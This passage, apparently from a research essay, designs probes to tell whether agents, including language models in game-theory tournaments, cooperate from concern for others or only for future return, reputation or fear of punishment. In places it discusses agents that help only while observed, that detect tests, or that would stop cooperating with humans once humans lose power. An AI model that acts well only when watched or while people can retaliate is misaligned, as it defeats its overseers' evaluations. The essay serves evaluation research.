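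With these payoffs, a selfish player who counts every point equally does best by cooperating with a GRIM partner if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. That chance was 90 per cent in the first setting, 75 in the second and 25 in the third. A selfish player therefore had a clear reason to change its behaviour only in the third.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as this calculation predicts. It cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves in the first setting, 77 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third. Hostile partners cannot explain the drop, because about three quarters of all moves in the third setting were opening moves, which the model chose with no history to react to. Matches there lasted only 1.33 rounds on average.

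The cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rose instead, from 88 and 87 per cent in the first two settings to 96 per cent in the third. Selection eliminated it after two phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play in the third setting as pure, unconditional cooperation, since it never defected first. But they also report that it retaliated in five cases after a partner had exploited it, and it cooperated after only about one in six such betrayals.

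These cooperation rates support calling Gemini an instrumental cooperator, but the prompt had told it to be selfish, so they are little evidence of what it would pursue without that instruction. It is doubtful that GPT-4o mini is a terminal cooperator, even though its rates alone would suggest it, because it had received the same instruction.

The models wrote a rationale for every move, 31,949 in all, and two other language models coded a random tenth of them. In the third setting, 146 of Gemini's 148 coded rationales mentioned how long the match might last, but only 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10 did. One of GPT-4o mini's rationales cited the 75 per cent chance of an ending but proposed cooperating anyway because this "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds if the game continues". This reason is instrumental, though the model weighed it badly against the chance of an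 ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that the model follows a general rule of being nice in a long game and is not very sensitive to the actual numbers.

The retaliation is also evidence against a fixed concern for others. In a single round, an agent needs a concern weight (α) of at least two thirds to cooperate with a partner that will cooperate, because it gives up 2 points to bring the partner 3. It needs only one quarter to cooperate with a partner that will defect, because it gives up 1 point to bring the partner 4. Any fixed weight too low for cooperating with defectors is therefore also too low for cooperating with cooperators, yet GPT-4o mini cooperated with cooperators and punished exploiters. A habit resembling tit-for-tat fits this behavior better, as would concern reserved for partners that behave well. Disregard of the horizon is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is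 limited to ten coded rationales and a handful of betrayals from one tournament. A planting task would have been a more direct test.

In the third setting, there was one coded case where Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. Its rationale shows that it had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the choice, since cooperating would have made sense if matches did average four rounds. But one case is weak evidence that a model's stated reasons are generally its real ones.

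### What a known last round adds

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used a game whose length the players knew in advance. Three instances of the same model (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large) played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a player could keep 10 units or put them in a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally among the three. Contributions collapsed in the final rounds, and the players converged on contributing nothing. Players prompted to be selfish converged early. Among those prompted to be cooperative, some kept contributing until late in the game while others stopped.

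Refusing to contribute in the last round is stronger evidence that an agent lacks concern for the others when the multiplier is high. At 1.1, a contributor loses 6.33 units to give the other two a total of 7.33, or 0.86 units lost per unit they gain, and even a fairly caring agent would refuse. At 2.9, it loses 0.33 units to give them 19.33, or about 0.02 per unit. An agent that understands the game and still refuses in the last round at 2.9 has almost no concern for the other two.

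The decline is also hard to attribute to the ending. Contributions started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and fell as the game went on, so players may have been reacting to one another's free-riding. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell a second set of groups that the game has twenty rounds and compare behaviour in round ten, which is the last round for one set and the midpoint for the other. Using scripted partners with the same record of contributions in both sets would remove the remaining differences. Each model's average comes from only six to ten runs, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

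Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, write complete strategies that then competed in matches of 1,000 rounds. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. But a selfish player has as much reason to cooperate over 1,000 rounds as a caring one, and every match had that length, so the results don't show whether the cooperation depended on future interactions.

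### Lingering belief in another round

An agent told that a round is the last may doubt it, perhaps because it suspects a test. If a selfish agent gives another round a credence of p, and expects a refusal to end its partner's help, it helps while the sacrifice r is at most p × d. With a patience d of 0.6 and a credence of 0.1, that limit is 0.06. To help at the sacrifices of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45 in the last section's test plan, A would need credences of about 0.08, 0.33 and 0.75. Help at 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of concern, since a slight doubt would produce it. A would help at 0.45 only if it largely disbelieved the announcement.

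The experimenter can use the planting task to measure this doubt and correct for it, without having to remove it. The most that an agent will give up now for one unit in the next round is p × d. If it gives up at most 0.06 for that unit and at most 0.20 to help, putting 0.06 in place of δ in the threshold formula leaves a concern weight of about 0.14.

Selection may build such doubt into an agent. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) tried to explain why people give money to anonymous strangers in one-shot experiments. They pointed out that no one can be certain of never meeting a living person again. They also argued that mistaking a one-shot meeting for the start of a relationship wastes only one act of help, while the opposite mistake is far more harmful because the agent loses everything the relationship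 would have brought.

Suppose that helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, that a repeated game lasts ten rounds on average, and that the partner plays tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, the agent gets 20 from mutual help but only 3 if it always refuses. It therefore loses 17 by refusing in a repeated game, compared with 1 by helping in a one-off game. Helping has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent estimates the chance of a repeated game at more than 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent.

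Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations, randomly assigning pairs to one-shot or repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent saw only a noisy cue about which kind of game it was in, then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. In one set of simulations, agents drew the best possible conclusion from the cue, and the evolving trait was their probability of cooperating when they believed the game was one-shot. In another, agents always defected when they believed the game was one-shot, and the evolving trait was how much evidence they needed to believe it. Selection favoured agents that cooperated even when they had strong evidence of being in a one-shot game.

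These two designs give agents different motives. An agent that is slow to believe the game is ending cooperates instrumentally, because it overestimates its chance of meeting its partner again. An agent that cooperates despite believing the game is one-shot is closest to acting from habit, since it neither pursues a later return nor represents its partner's welfare. Both would help in an announced last round, but the planting task could separate them, since the first agent should keep planting and the second should stop. However, the first agent's bias might apply only to beliefs about meeting partners again, not about crops. The crop should therefore ripen only if the agent meets the same partner again, so that the returns from planting and helping depend on the same event.

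Theorists disagree about whether this explanation applies to people. Zefferman rejects it in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation* and takes the model to demonstrate the benefits of a "norm psychology" instead. Other theorists attribute the same generosity to genetic or cultural group selection, as *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* recounts. The result also depends on how partners react to a refusal. If an agent could refuse once and then cooperate with a partner that forgave it, it would earn 21 instead of 20 in the example above, and it would lose nothing by making the second mistake. A tester who knows the selection environment should therefore check whether partners there forgave a first refusal. If they didn't, and games were long, generosity in a one-shot game is weaker evidence of concern.

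### First reactions and second thoughts

*Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models the evolution of agents that can act on intuition or deliberate first, in a world with both one-shot and repeated games. An agent acting on intuition responds the same way to both kinds of game. Deliberating lets it tell them apart but carries a fitness penalty. When repeated games are common enough, selection favours agents that cooperate by intuition and switch to defection if they deliberate and find that the game is one-shot. If a tester gives such an agent no chance to deliberate, it will cooperate in the last round and look like a terminal cooperator.

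Bear and Rand also found that selection never favours the reverse type, which deliberates to override an impulse to defect. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) revisits that finding in a broader model, and *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) examines error-prone deliberation and intuition that responds to context. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* reports that structured populations favour cooperation without deliberation even more strongly, which is relevant to any evolutionary run that places offspring next to their parents.

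The evidence from people is mixed. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants in which experimenters had pushed people towards intuition or deliberation. Intuition increased cooperation, but only where selfishness was always the best option, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Yet in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people distracted by a second task cooperated less. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* also argues that intuitions are selfish and social heuristics are weak.

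*Rethinking spontaneous giving* offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Its experiments used extreme time pressure, while earlier studies had used light pressure, and the extreme pressure made people more selfish. People may need a little thought to recognise that an unfamiliar situation resembles a familiar one where cooperation benefits them, and more thought to notice that it differs. If so, cooperation would be highest with a moderate amount of deliberation.

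Experimenters have only rough control over how much people think. Time limits usually run from five to ten seconds, and as Capraro notes, participants can deliberate freely while they read the instructions. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can set the exact number of planning steps, or allow or forbid a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The remedy is to repeat the last-round probe at several settings, from no deliberation to as much as the agent can use. Help that disappears with more deliberation came from a reflex that the agent's considered aims don't support, though help that persists could still be a habit that deliberation doesn't affect. An evolved network that turns its inputs into an action in a single pass doesn't deliberate, so the problem doesn't arise.

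Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for reasons before every move, so GPT-4o mini still cooperated after writing a paragraph of reasoning. But most of its reasoning in the third setting didn't mention the horizon, so it was unlikely to override a reflex to cooperate.

### Playing against a near-copy

Selection leaves a population descended from a few winners, so the most convenient partner for testing an agent is often its near-copy. In a one-shot donation game, a selfish agent may reason that its copy will decide as it does. Each does better if both help than if both refuse, so the agent helps, even though it expects no later round and does not care about its partner. The agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but an evolved agent may act on it either way.

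The effect on the probe can be large. Suppose the agent thinks its partner is 90 per cent likely to help if the agent helps, and 20 per cent likely if it refuses. The difference, k, is 0.7. Helping then lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the benefit it expects from its partner by 0.7 × b, so a selfish agent helps while r is at most 0.7. For agents with some concern, the same algebra as before shows that k replaces δ in the threshold formula. An experimenter who had removed every future round and found a threshold of 0.7 would therefore report a concern weight of 0.7 for a selfish agent whose actual weight is zero.

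None of the language-model studies settles whether this happens. Huynh and colleagues formed each group from three instances of one model. Zúñiga Bolívar built each population from a single model's strategies and left the question of mixed populations open. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's third setting, copies of Gemini made up 17 of the 24 agents by the fourth phase and still defected against one another. But the prompts did not identify the opponent, so a copy had no particular reason to expect its opponent to make the same choice.

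An agent may treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's if the two share a lineage. The remedy is to pair it with a partner evolved in a separate run from different starting genomes, preferably with a different type of controller. The experimenter can check whether this worked by having the agent bet on its partner's move. If its bets depend on whether it has just decided to help, it still treats its own choice as evidence.

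An agent that helps its copies and refuses strangers may expect a copy to choose as it does, or it may care about its own kind. To find out which, the experimenter can keep the copy as the recipient but let a coin flip decide the copy's move, after checking that the agent understands this. The agent's choice is then no evidence of what the copy will do. An agent that helped because it expected the copy to do the same should stop, while an agent that cares about its own kind should continue, since the copy still receives the benefit.

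## Removing observers, identity and the partner's power to respond

An agent that will never meet its partner again may still gain by helping. Other agents may hear what it did and treat it accordingly, or the partner could punish a refusal immediately. An anonymity probe removes the consequences that depend on someone knowing what the agent did. A power probe lets everyone know what the agent did but removes the partner's ability to respond.

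### Five routes for the news to travel

Hiding the agent's name isn't enough to make it anonymous. Someone who will act on the agent's choice can learn of it in at least five ways, and a selfish agent has a reason to help as long as it believes any of them is possible.

| Route | How a refusal could catch up with the agent | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's memory | The partner recognises the agent later | Erase the partner's memory after the round |
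| Records open to third parties | Future partners look up what the agent did | Keep no record that another agent can read |
| Identity tags | A name, number or colour links the choice to the agent | Give the agent a new random tag every round |
| Signs of kinship | Others work out the agent's lineage and treat its relatives, or the agent itself, accordingly | Replace its visible markers with ones unrelated to its ancestry |
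| The experimenter's view | Whoever runs the test may reward, alter or delete the agent | Keep only totals over many copies |

In a simulation the experimenter controls what every agent perceives, so closing the first four routes takes little effort. The agent also has to know they are closed. If the experimenter deletes the records without telling a selfish agent, that agent has as much reason to help as before.

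Whether it matters that the experimenter is watching depends on the agent. An evolved robot that has never perceived an experimenter can't be helping in order to please one, even though the experimenter's scoring shaped all its ancestors. A language model may well expect somebody to read its answers, which raises the wider problem of agents that recognise when they are being tested.

### Double-blind experiments with people

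With human participants, the experimenter is the hardest observer to remove. Economists have studied this problem in the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator would keep everything, but *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) describes a well-known early experiment in which 70 per cent of dictators gave something away and recipients received 24 per cent of the money on average.

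The players in such experiments did not know one another's identities, but the experimenter knew who had given what. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that dictators gave to avoid seeming greedy to the experimenter, or in the hope of being invited to later experiments. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (working paper 1991, journal article 1994), they devised a "double-blind" version in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter could connect a choice with a person.

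Each session had fifteen people in one room and fourteen in another. One of the fifteen served as a paid monitor and handed an unmarked envelope to each of the other fourteen, who were the dictators. Twelve of the envelopes each held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips, and the other two each held twenty blank slips. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, pocketed ten pieces of paper in any mixture of bills and slips, and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so that all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. The monitor then carried them to the other room and gave one to each recipient. A recipient who found only blank slips could not tell whether the dictator had kept the money or had never had any.

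Over three sessions, 36 dictators chose how to divide a sum of money. About two thirds gave nothing, and 84 per cent gave at most a dollar. Two gave half, and one gave nine dollars. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because of what others might think or do, and that a private taste for fairness plays a small part.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity from the experimenter. The double-blind sessions also paid a larger fee for turning up, put a fellow participant in charge of the envelopes and prevented recipients from working out what a dictator had done. Any of these might have lowered giving. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, varied only the anonymity between experimenter and participant, in the same way in three widely used games, and found no significant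 effect in any of them. So it is uncertain how much of people's generosity depends on whether the experimenter can see their choices.

There is better evidence that some giving survives anonymity. Koch and Normann repeated the double-blind procedure with coins and metal discs in place of bills and slips. They posted the money to people picked at random from British telephone directories, whom the dictators would never meet. This also addresses a caveat that the Experimental Economics Center (2006) lists for the original experiment, that all its participants were undergraduates at one university. In one group, the recipients also received the instructions, so they could see how generous the dictator had been. In the other, they received only the money and did not know that an experiment had taken place.

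When recipients knew about the game, 21 of 36 dictators kept everything and the average gift was 10.3 per cent of the money; when recipients knew nothing, the figures were 23 of 36 and 9.4 per cent. Koch and Normann conclude that under full anonymity it makes no difference whether recipients can judge the dictator. Their data are too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the share of givers runs from about −17 to +28 percentage points. But more than a third of the dictators gave money to strangers who didn't know there was a dictator to thank or blame, and a desire for approval can't easily explain that. Concern for the recipient can, but as Koch and Normann point out, so can a warm glow or a wish to avoid guilt. If an agent still helps when all five routes are closed, that therefore shows only that it wasn't helping because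 of what others would do if they found out.

People may also respond to signs of an observer when nobody is there. Koch and Normann cite an experiment in which a stylised pair of eyes increased giving. A drawing can't affect anyone's reputation, so this response looks more like habit than calculation. A tester can try to distinguish the two with separate trials. In one, the tester establishes that nobody can see the agent, then shows it the usual signs of an onlooker. In the other, the tester lets others watch without those signs and tells the agent in some other way that they are watching. An agent that helps for its reputation should respond to whether others can really see it, while a habitual cooperator should respond to the signs.

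### Switching reputation off

Reputation is easiest to manipulate in a game where agents learn about each other only from a record. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built such a game for language models. Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each. In each round, half act as donors, and a donor's partner receives twice what the donor gives up, so the cost-benefit ratio r is 0.5. No agent meets the same partner again, which rules out direct reciprocity, and the agents do not know how many rounds there will be.

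The donor sees a short record of its partner's past conduct. It lists what the partner gave when it was last a donor, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations. Selection acts only on the written strategies, since the underlying trained models do not change.

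Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o, and it rose and then crashed in some runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity for cooperation to grow. The first generation's average donation was between 50 and 54 per cent in the three successful Claude runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. These results don't show why an agent gave, because its reputation was always at stake and it had been prompted to maximise its own units.

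Vallinder and Hughes also shortened the record from three steps to one. Cooperation then increased less with Claude and did not emerge with Gemini. Donors could still see their partner's latest gift, so this was not an anonymity test. But they could no longer see whether the partner had been stingy with a generous agent or had punished a selfish one.

The probe should leave the partner's record visible and truthfully tell the donor that its own choice in this round will not be recorded. A donor that cares about generous partners should still give to them, while one that was building a reputation should stop. If the record were deleted altogether, a terminal cooperator that cares only about generous partners might also stop giving, because it could no longer use the record to recognise them.

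The experimenter can also make the donor's choice public only some of the time. Vallinder and Hughes cite a result about populations whose members help only partners with a good enough reputation. This strategy can withstand free riders if the chance that a donor knows its partner's reputation, multiplied by b, exceeds c. By a similar calculation, a selfish donor that expects to lose a gift of the same size whenever its refusal is recorded should give only while the chance of being recorded is at least r. In this game r is 0.5, so a selfish donor's giving should drop sharply as the announced chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4. An agent that gives for the partner's sake has no reason to change its behaviour at that point.

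### Help aimed at particular partners

Selection often favours help that goes only to certain partners. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) demonstrated this in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each organism had 100 instructions and lived in one of 3,600 cells. The experimenters added instructions that let an organism give energy to a neighbour. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and an organism could donate up to 100 times in its life.

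When organisms had instructions for giving either to a parent or offspring or to a random neighbour, they evolved to give to their kin almost as often as the limit allowed, and selection worked against random giving. The experimenters then added an instruction for giving only to neighbours whose programs were more than 85 per cent the same as the donor's. Such similarity identifies fellow altruists more accurately than kinship does. Giving shifted almost entirely to the new instruction, which organisms used about 90 times each, compared with fewer than 10 times for the kin instruction.

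Genetic resemblance wasn't essential either. One instruction directed gifts only to neighbours that carried the same instruction and gave exactly as often as the donor did. Selection favoured this instruction over those that targeted kin or genetically similar neighbours, although the programs of donor and recipient differed by about 53 mutations on average, compared with 14 under kin targeting. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, likewise studied altruism guided by arbitrary markers that evolve along with it. An agent's help may therefore depend on a cue that an experimenter wouldn't think to look for.

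Like the token-pushing robots, the digital organisms almost certainly had no motive for giving. A more complex agent from a similar selection environment might genuinely care only about its kin.

Masking identity could make such an agent look selfish. Suppose it has a concern weight (α) of 0.6 for kin and zero for strangers. When it sees a relative, it helps at r = 1/3. If the partner is masked and the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the partner is kin, its expected concern is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it refuses. It cares about kin as much as before, but doesn't know whether the partner is a relative. People respond to a partner's identity too. In *What's in a name*, Charness and Gneezy (2008) told dictators the recipient's family name, and giving rose from 18.3 to 27.2 per cent.

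Masking only one party at a time avoids this error. The table gives predictions for a single round at r = 1/3. In that round, the partner can't respond, but third parties can reward the agent if they know who it is.

| Why the agent helps | Agent masked, partner visible | Agent visible, partner masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for any partner (α = 0.6) | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Concern for kin only | Helps kin | Stops | Stops |
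| Reputation | Stops | Helps, unless its reputation depends on whom it helps | Stops |
| Habit triggered by signs of kinship | Helps kin | Stops | Stops |

An experimenter can distinguish concern for kin from a desire for reputation by masking only the agent's identity, but not by masking both parties' identities, as a cautious experimenter might do first. Neither design distinguishes concern for kin from a habit triggered by the signs of kinship. To separate those two, the experimenter has to stop the help from reaching its recipient.

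Another result from the digital organisms suggests that an agent that helps for its reputation may give only as much as others require. In one set of trials, an organism qualified for gifts from others only after making a certain number itself. Clune and colleagues set this number at 1, 25, 50 and 100, and each time the organisms evolved to give about that often and hardly more. Similarly, Koch and Normann mention that charities often receive donations just large enough to put the donor into a more prestigious published category. A tester could announce a minimum gift that third parties will recognise, and then change it. The digital organisms adjusted over many generations, so their giving reflects what selection rewarded. If a single agent with its learning frozen gives exactly the minimum each time it is raised or lowered, the agent itself is probably tracking what others will reward.

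### Taking away the veto

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The dictator game removes the option to reject, so comparing offers in the two games shows how much of the proposer's generosity depends on that option.

A selfish proposer may make generous offers if it fears rejection. Suppose it has 10 dollars to divide and believes the other player will accept 5 but has an even chance of rejecting 3. Offering 5 leaves it with 5 dollars, while offering 3 leaves it with 7 dollars half the time, or 3.50 on average. It therefore offers half, even though it doesn't care what the other player receives.

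In the ordinary ultimatum game that Hoffman and colleagues ran, more than 85 per cent of proposers offered at least 4 of the 10 dollars. In the corresponding dictator game, only about 20 per cent of dictators gave that much. Fear that the recipient would reject a low offer probably explains most of the difference, so an experimenter who had seen only the ultimatum offers would have greatly overestimated people's concern for one another. But Hoffman and colleagues could still see what the dictators gave, so even that generosity may not have been entirely for the recipient's sake.

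Researchers have also given both games to language models. Vallinder and Hughes mention early studies in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people did in the dictator game, and GPT-4 rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

A dictator-style game also helps when the partner is a near-copy of the agent. The partner makes no choice, so the agent can't treat its own decision as evidence of what the partner will do.

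### Lowering the chance of punishment

Punishment can influence an agent even if it hardly ever happens. In a variant of their donor game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend units to take away twice as many from their partner. Claude agents used this option in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, yet ended up richer on average than in the game without it. Gemini agents used it in about 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Each model had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so chance may account for some of Claude's gain. Still, agents seldom have to carry out a threat that works, so the threat of punishment may have affected their behaviour even if a log records no punishments.

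The experimenter can lower the chance of punishment in steps. Suppose that helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 unit, and that refusing brings a penalty of 4 units with probability p. The game has one round, and punishing doesn't lower the partner's payoff. Refusing lowers a selfish agent's payoff by 4p on average, so it helps while 4p is at least 1 and stops when p falls below 0.25.

An agent with some concern also counts α times the benefit b that its partner receives. It helps while

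αb + 4p ≥ 1.

If αb is above 1, the agent never stops cooperating, even at p = 0. This is the familiar condition that α must exceed r. With weaker concern, the agent stops when p falls below a threshold that depends on α. With b = 3, an agent with α = 0.1 stops below p = 0.175, and one with α = 0.2 stops below p = 0.10.

A sharp drop in helping at a predicted value of p is better evidence than behaviour at p = 0, where help and refusal each have several possible explanations, as they do in a last round. If most copies of an agent help at p = 0.30 and most refuse at p = 0.20, the result matches what a selfish calculation predicts, and few other explanations predict the same drop.

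The experimenter can then change the penalty and see whether the stopping point moves. For a selfish agent, a penalty of 8 should move it from 0.25 to 0.125, and a penalty of 2 should move it to 0.50. This helps distinguish an agent that calculates from one that follows a fixed rule. If refusals in the selection environment always brought a penalty of 4, the agent might have evolved to help whenever p is above 0.25, and it would keep doing so whatever the penalty was.

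An agent's attitude to risk can distort the estimate of α. A selfish agent that treats the 4-unit penalty as if it were 6 units will keep helping until p falls below about 0.17, and the formula would then give an α of about 0.11. To correct for this, the experimenter can use a variant of the non-social control to measure how much the agent values avoiding the threat. The experimenter makes the agent refuse, then offers to sell it full protection from the penalty. P is the highest price the agent will pay. The agent should help while αb + P is at least 1, so αb equals 1 − P at its stopping point. If P is 1 at that point, the agent is selfish, whatever the value of p. If P is 0.4, αb is 0.6, and with b = 3 the concern weight α is 0.2.

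### Refusing, leaving and producing

A partner that can't punish may still be able to refuse a deal, leave for another partner, or withhold something the agent needs. The experimenter can vary a different quantity for each of these powers, and each has a point at which a selfish agent should stop cooperating. In the hypothetical cases below, all the consequences arrive at once, so the agent's patience doesn't matter.

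| Partner's power | Example | What the experimenter varies | When a selfish agent stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse | The agent divides 10 units, and the partner vetoes any offer below 4 | The chance that a veto takes effect | Below 0.4 |
| To leave | Helping costs 1, and the partner leaves if the agent refuses | The price of finding an equally good partner | Below 1 |
| To produce | Helping costs 1, and without help the partner can't make a product worth 2 to the agent | The share of the product that the agent can get elsewhere for nothing | Above one half |

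The figure for the veto comes from comparing two offers. Offering 4 leaves the agent with 6 units, while offering nothing leaves it with 10 unless a veto takes effect. If the veto has a 0.4 chance of taking effect, both offers are worth 6 units on average.

The partner's power to produce is directly relevant to Hendrycks's fear that AI agents will cooperate with humans only while humans have something to offer. His prediction holds for an agent that stops helping once it can get more than half of the product elsewhere, but not for one that keeps helping when it can get all of it elsewhere and the partner has no other power over it.

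Removing one power at a time can mislead the experimenter when any one of several powers is enough to keep a selfish agent helping. Suppose that helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1, while refusing lowers it by an expected 2 through punishment and by another 2 because the partner leaves. If the experimenter removes only one of these powers, the agent still loses 2 by refusing, so a selfish agent keeps helping and passes either test. It stops helping only when the partner can neither punish nor leave. With four powers there are sixteen combinations of present and absent, and an experimenter who can restore the agent's saved state can test them all.

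### When power misleads the tester

Many agents will never have had complete power over a partner before the test. If p ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in the selection environment, selection never acted on what the agent's ancestors would have done at p = 0. An evolved network will still respond at p = 0, but its response may be an accident of how it extends the patterns that selection shaped. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing a penalty that puts the stopping point within the familiar range. With a penalty of 2, a selfish agent should stop at p = 0.50, a level of risk that its ancestors often met. This is a fairer test of the agent's motive, though the agent may still act on a different motive once its partner is powerless.

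An agent also won't use an advantage that it doesn't believe it has. Suppose that p was 0.9 in the selection environment, and that the agent gives only 70 per cent credence to an announcement that p is now zero. It then puts the chance of punishment at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. With a penalty of 4, its expected loss is 1.08 units, which is enough to keep a selfish agent helping a partner that can no longer hurt it. Offering the agent protection at a price would expose its doubt, because it would pay up to 1.08 units to avoid a penalty that the announcement had ruled out.

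People may also hesitate to use power they feel they haven't earned. Hoffman and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer in which pairs bargained over 14 dollars. In the first, the pairs bargained face to face, and one person, chosen by chance as the controller, would receive 12 dollars if they couldn't agree. All 12 pairs split the money equally, so each controller gave up 5 dollars. In the later experiment, controllers won the position in a contest, and the instructions stressed that they had earned it as a right. Only 4 of 22 pairs split equally. Hoffman and colleagues describe a property right as a guarantee against reprisal, and controllers chosen by chance may not have trusted that guarantee. They may also have thought it unfair to profit from luck, or the controllers who won the contest may have inferred from their instructions what the experimenter expected.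 A tester can give an artificial agent its advantage in more than one way and check whether the stopping point stays the same.

People's concern for a partner may change with the partner's power. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) reports experiments with a modified ultimatum game in which power shifted towards the person making the offer. Offers fell as that person's advantage grew, as one would expect from people guarding against rejection. But when the recipient had no power at all, offers rose again. The study attributes the rise to a change in how people saw the situation, because a powerless recipient made them feel responsible.

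An agent like this has no single concern weight. If tested only at p = 0, it would show a concern that it doesn't show to partners with a little power. Its sense of responsibility might also depend on being observed, since most of the dictators in the double-blind sessions gave their powerless recipients nothing. The experimenter should test the agent at both p = 0 and p = 0.05, with and without observers. The result at p = 0.05 matters more for an operator whose users will have a little power over the agent.

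## Changing what causes what in the environment

An intervention alters one causal link in the environment and leaves the rest alone, whereas ending a relationship, hiding the agent or disarming its partner changes several things at once. For example, the two players could keep meeting in full view of each other, but the partner would now return help whether or not the agent had helped. If the agent then stops helping, it was probably helping in order to get help back.

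*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

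### Drawing the causes

Ward and colleagues represent a situation as a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other events, and diamonds for what the agent values. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from its decision to something it values.

In the donation game, the decision to help has arrows to the agent's cost, the partner's gain and the partner's later help. The cost and the later help each have an arrow to the diamond. Unlike a purely instrumental cooperator's diagram, a terminal cooperator's also has an arrow straight from the partner's gain to the diamond.

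A diagram meant to identify an agent's reasons has to show what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision causes. An evolved agent that doesn't believe its help earns a return therefore can't be helping for the return, however reliably the return arrives.

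Suppose that helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that a partner who has seen the agent help returns the favour once, in the next round, which counts 0.9 times as much as this one. A selfish agent gets −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 by helping. If the partner were certain to return the favour whether or not the agent helped, the agent would get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by refusing. Refusing would then be at least as good as helping, so the agent intends the return.

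An agent with a concern weight (α) of 0.5 values the partner's gain at 1.5 and subtracts 0.5 for what the partner later gives up, so helping is worth −1 + 1.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75. If the return is guaranteed, refusing is worth 2.25. If the partner's gain is guaranteed instead, refusing is worth 1.5, because the agent forgoes the return. The agent keeps helping in both cases, so a tester who tried one guarantee at a time would find no motive. With both guarantees in place, refusing is worth 3.75 and the agent stops helping.

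Ward and colleagues allow for this by extending their definition to sets of outcomes. An agent intends a set if another action would be just as good were the whole set guaranteed, but not if only a smaller part of it were. Their example is a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because it doesn't help make the donation worthwhile.

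### Inferring intention from behaviour

A tester usually doesn't know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. The tester fixes an outcome at the value it would have had anyway and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If the agent does, and fixing less would not have caused the change, the agent intended the outcome.

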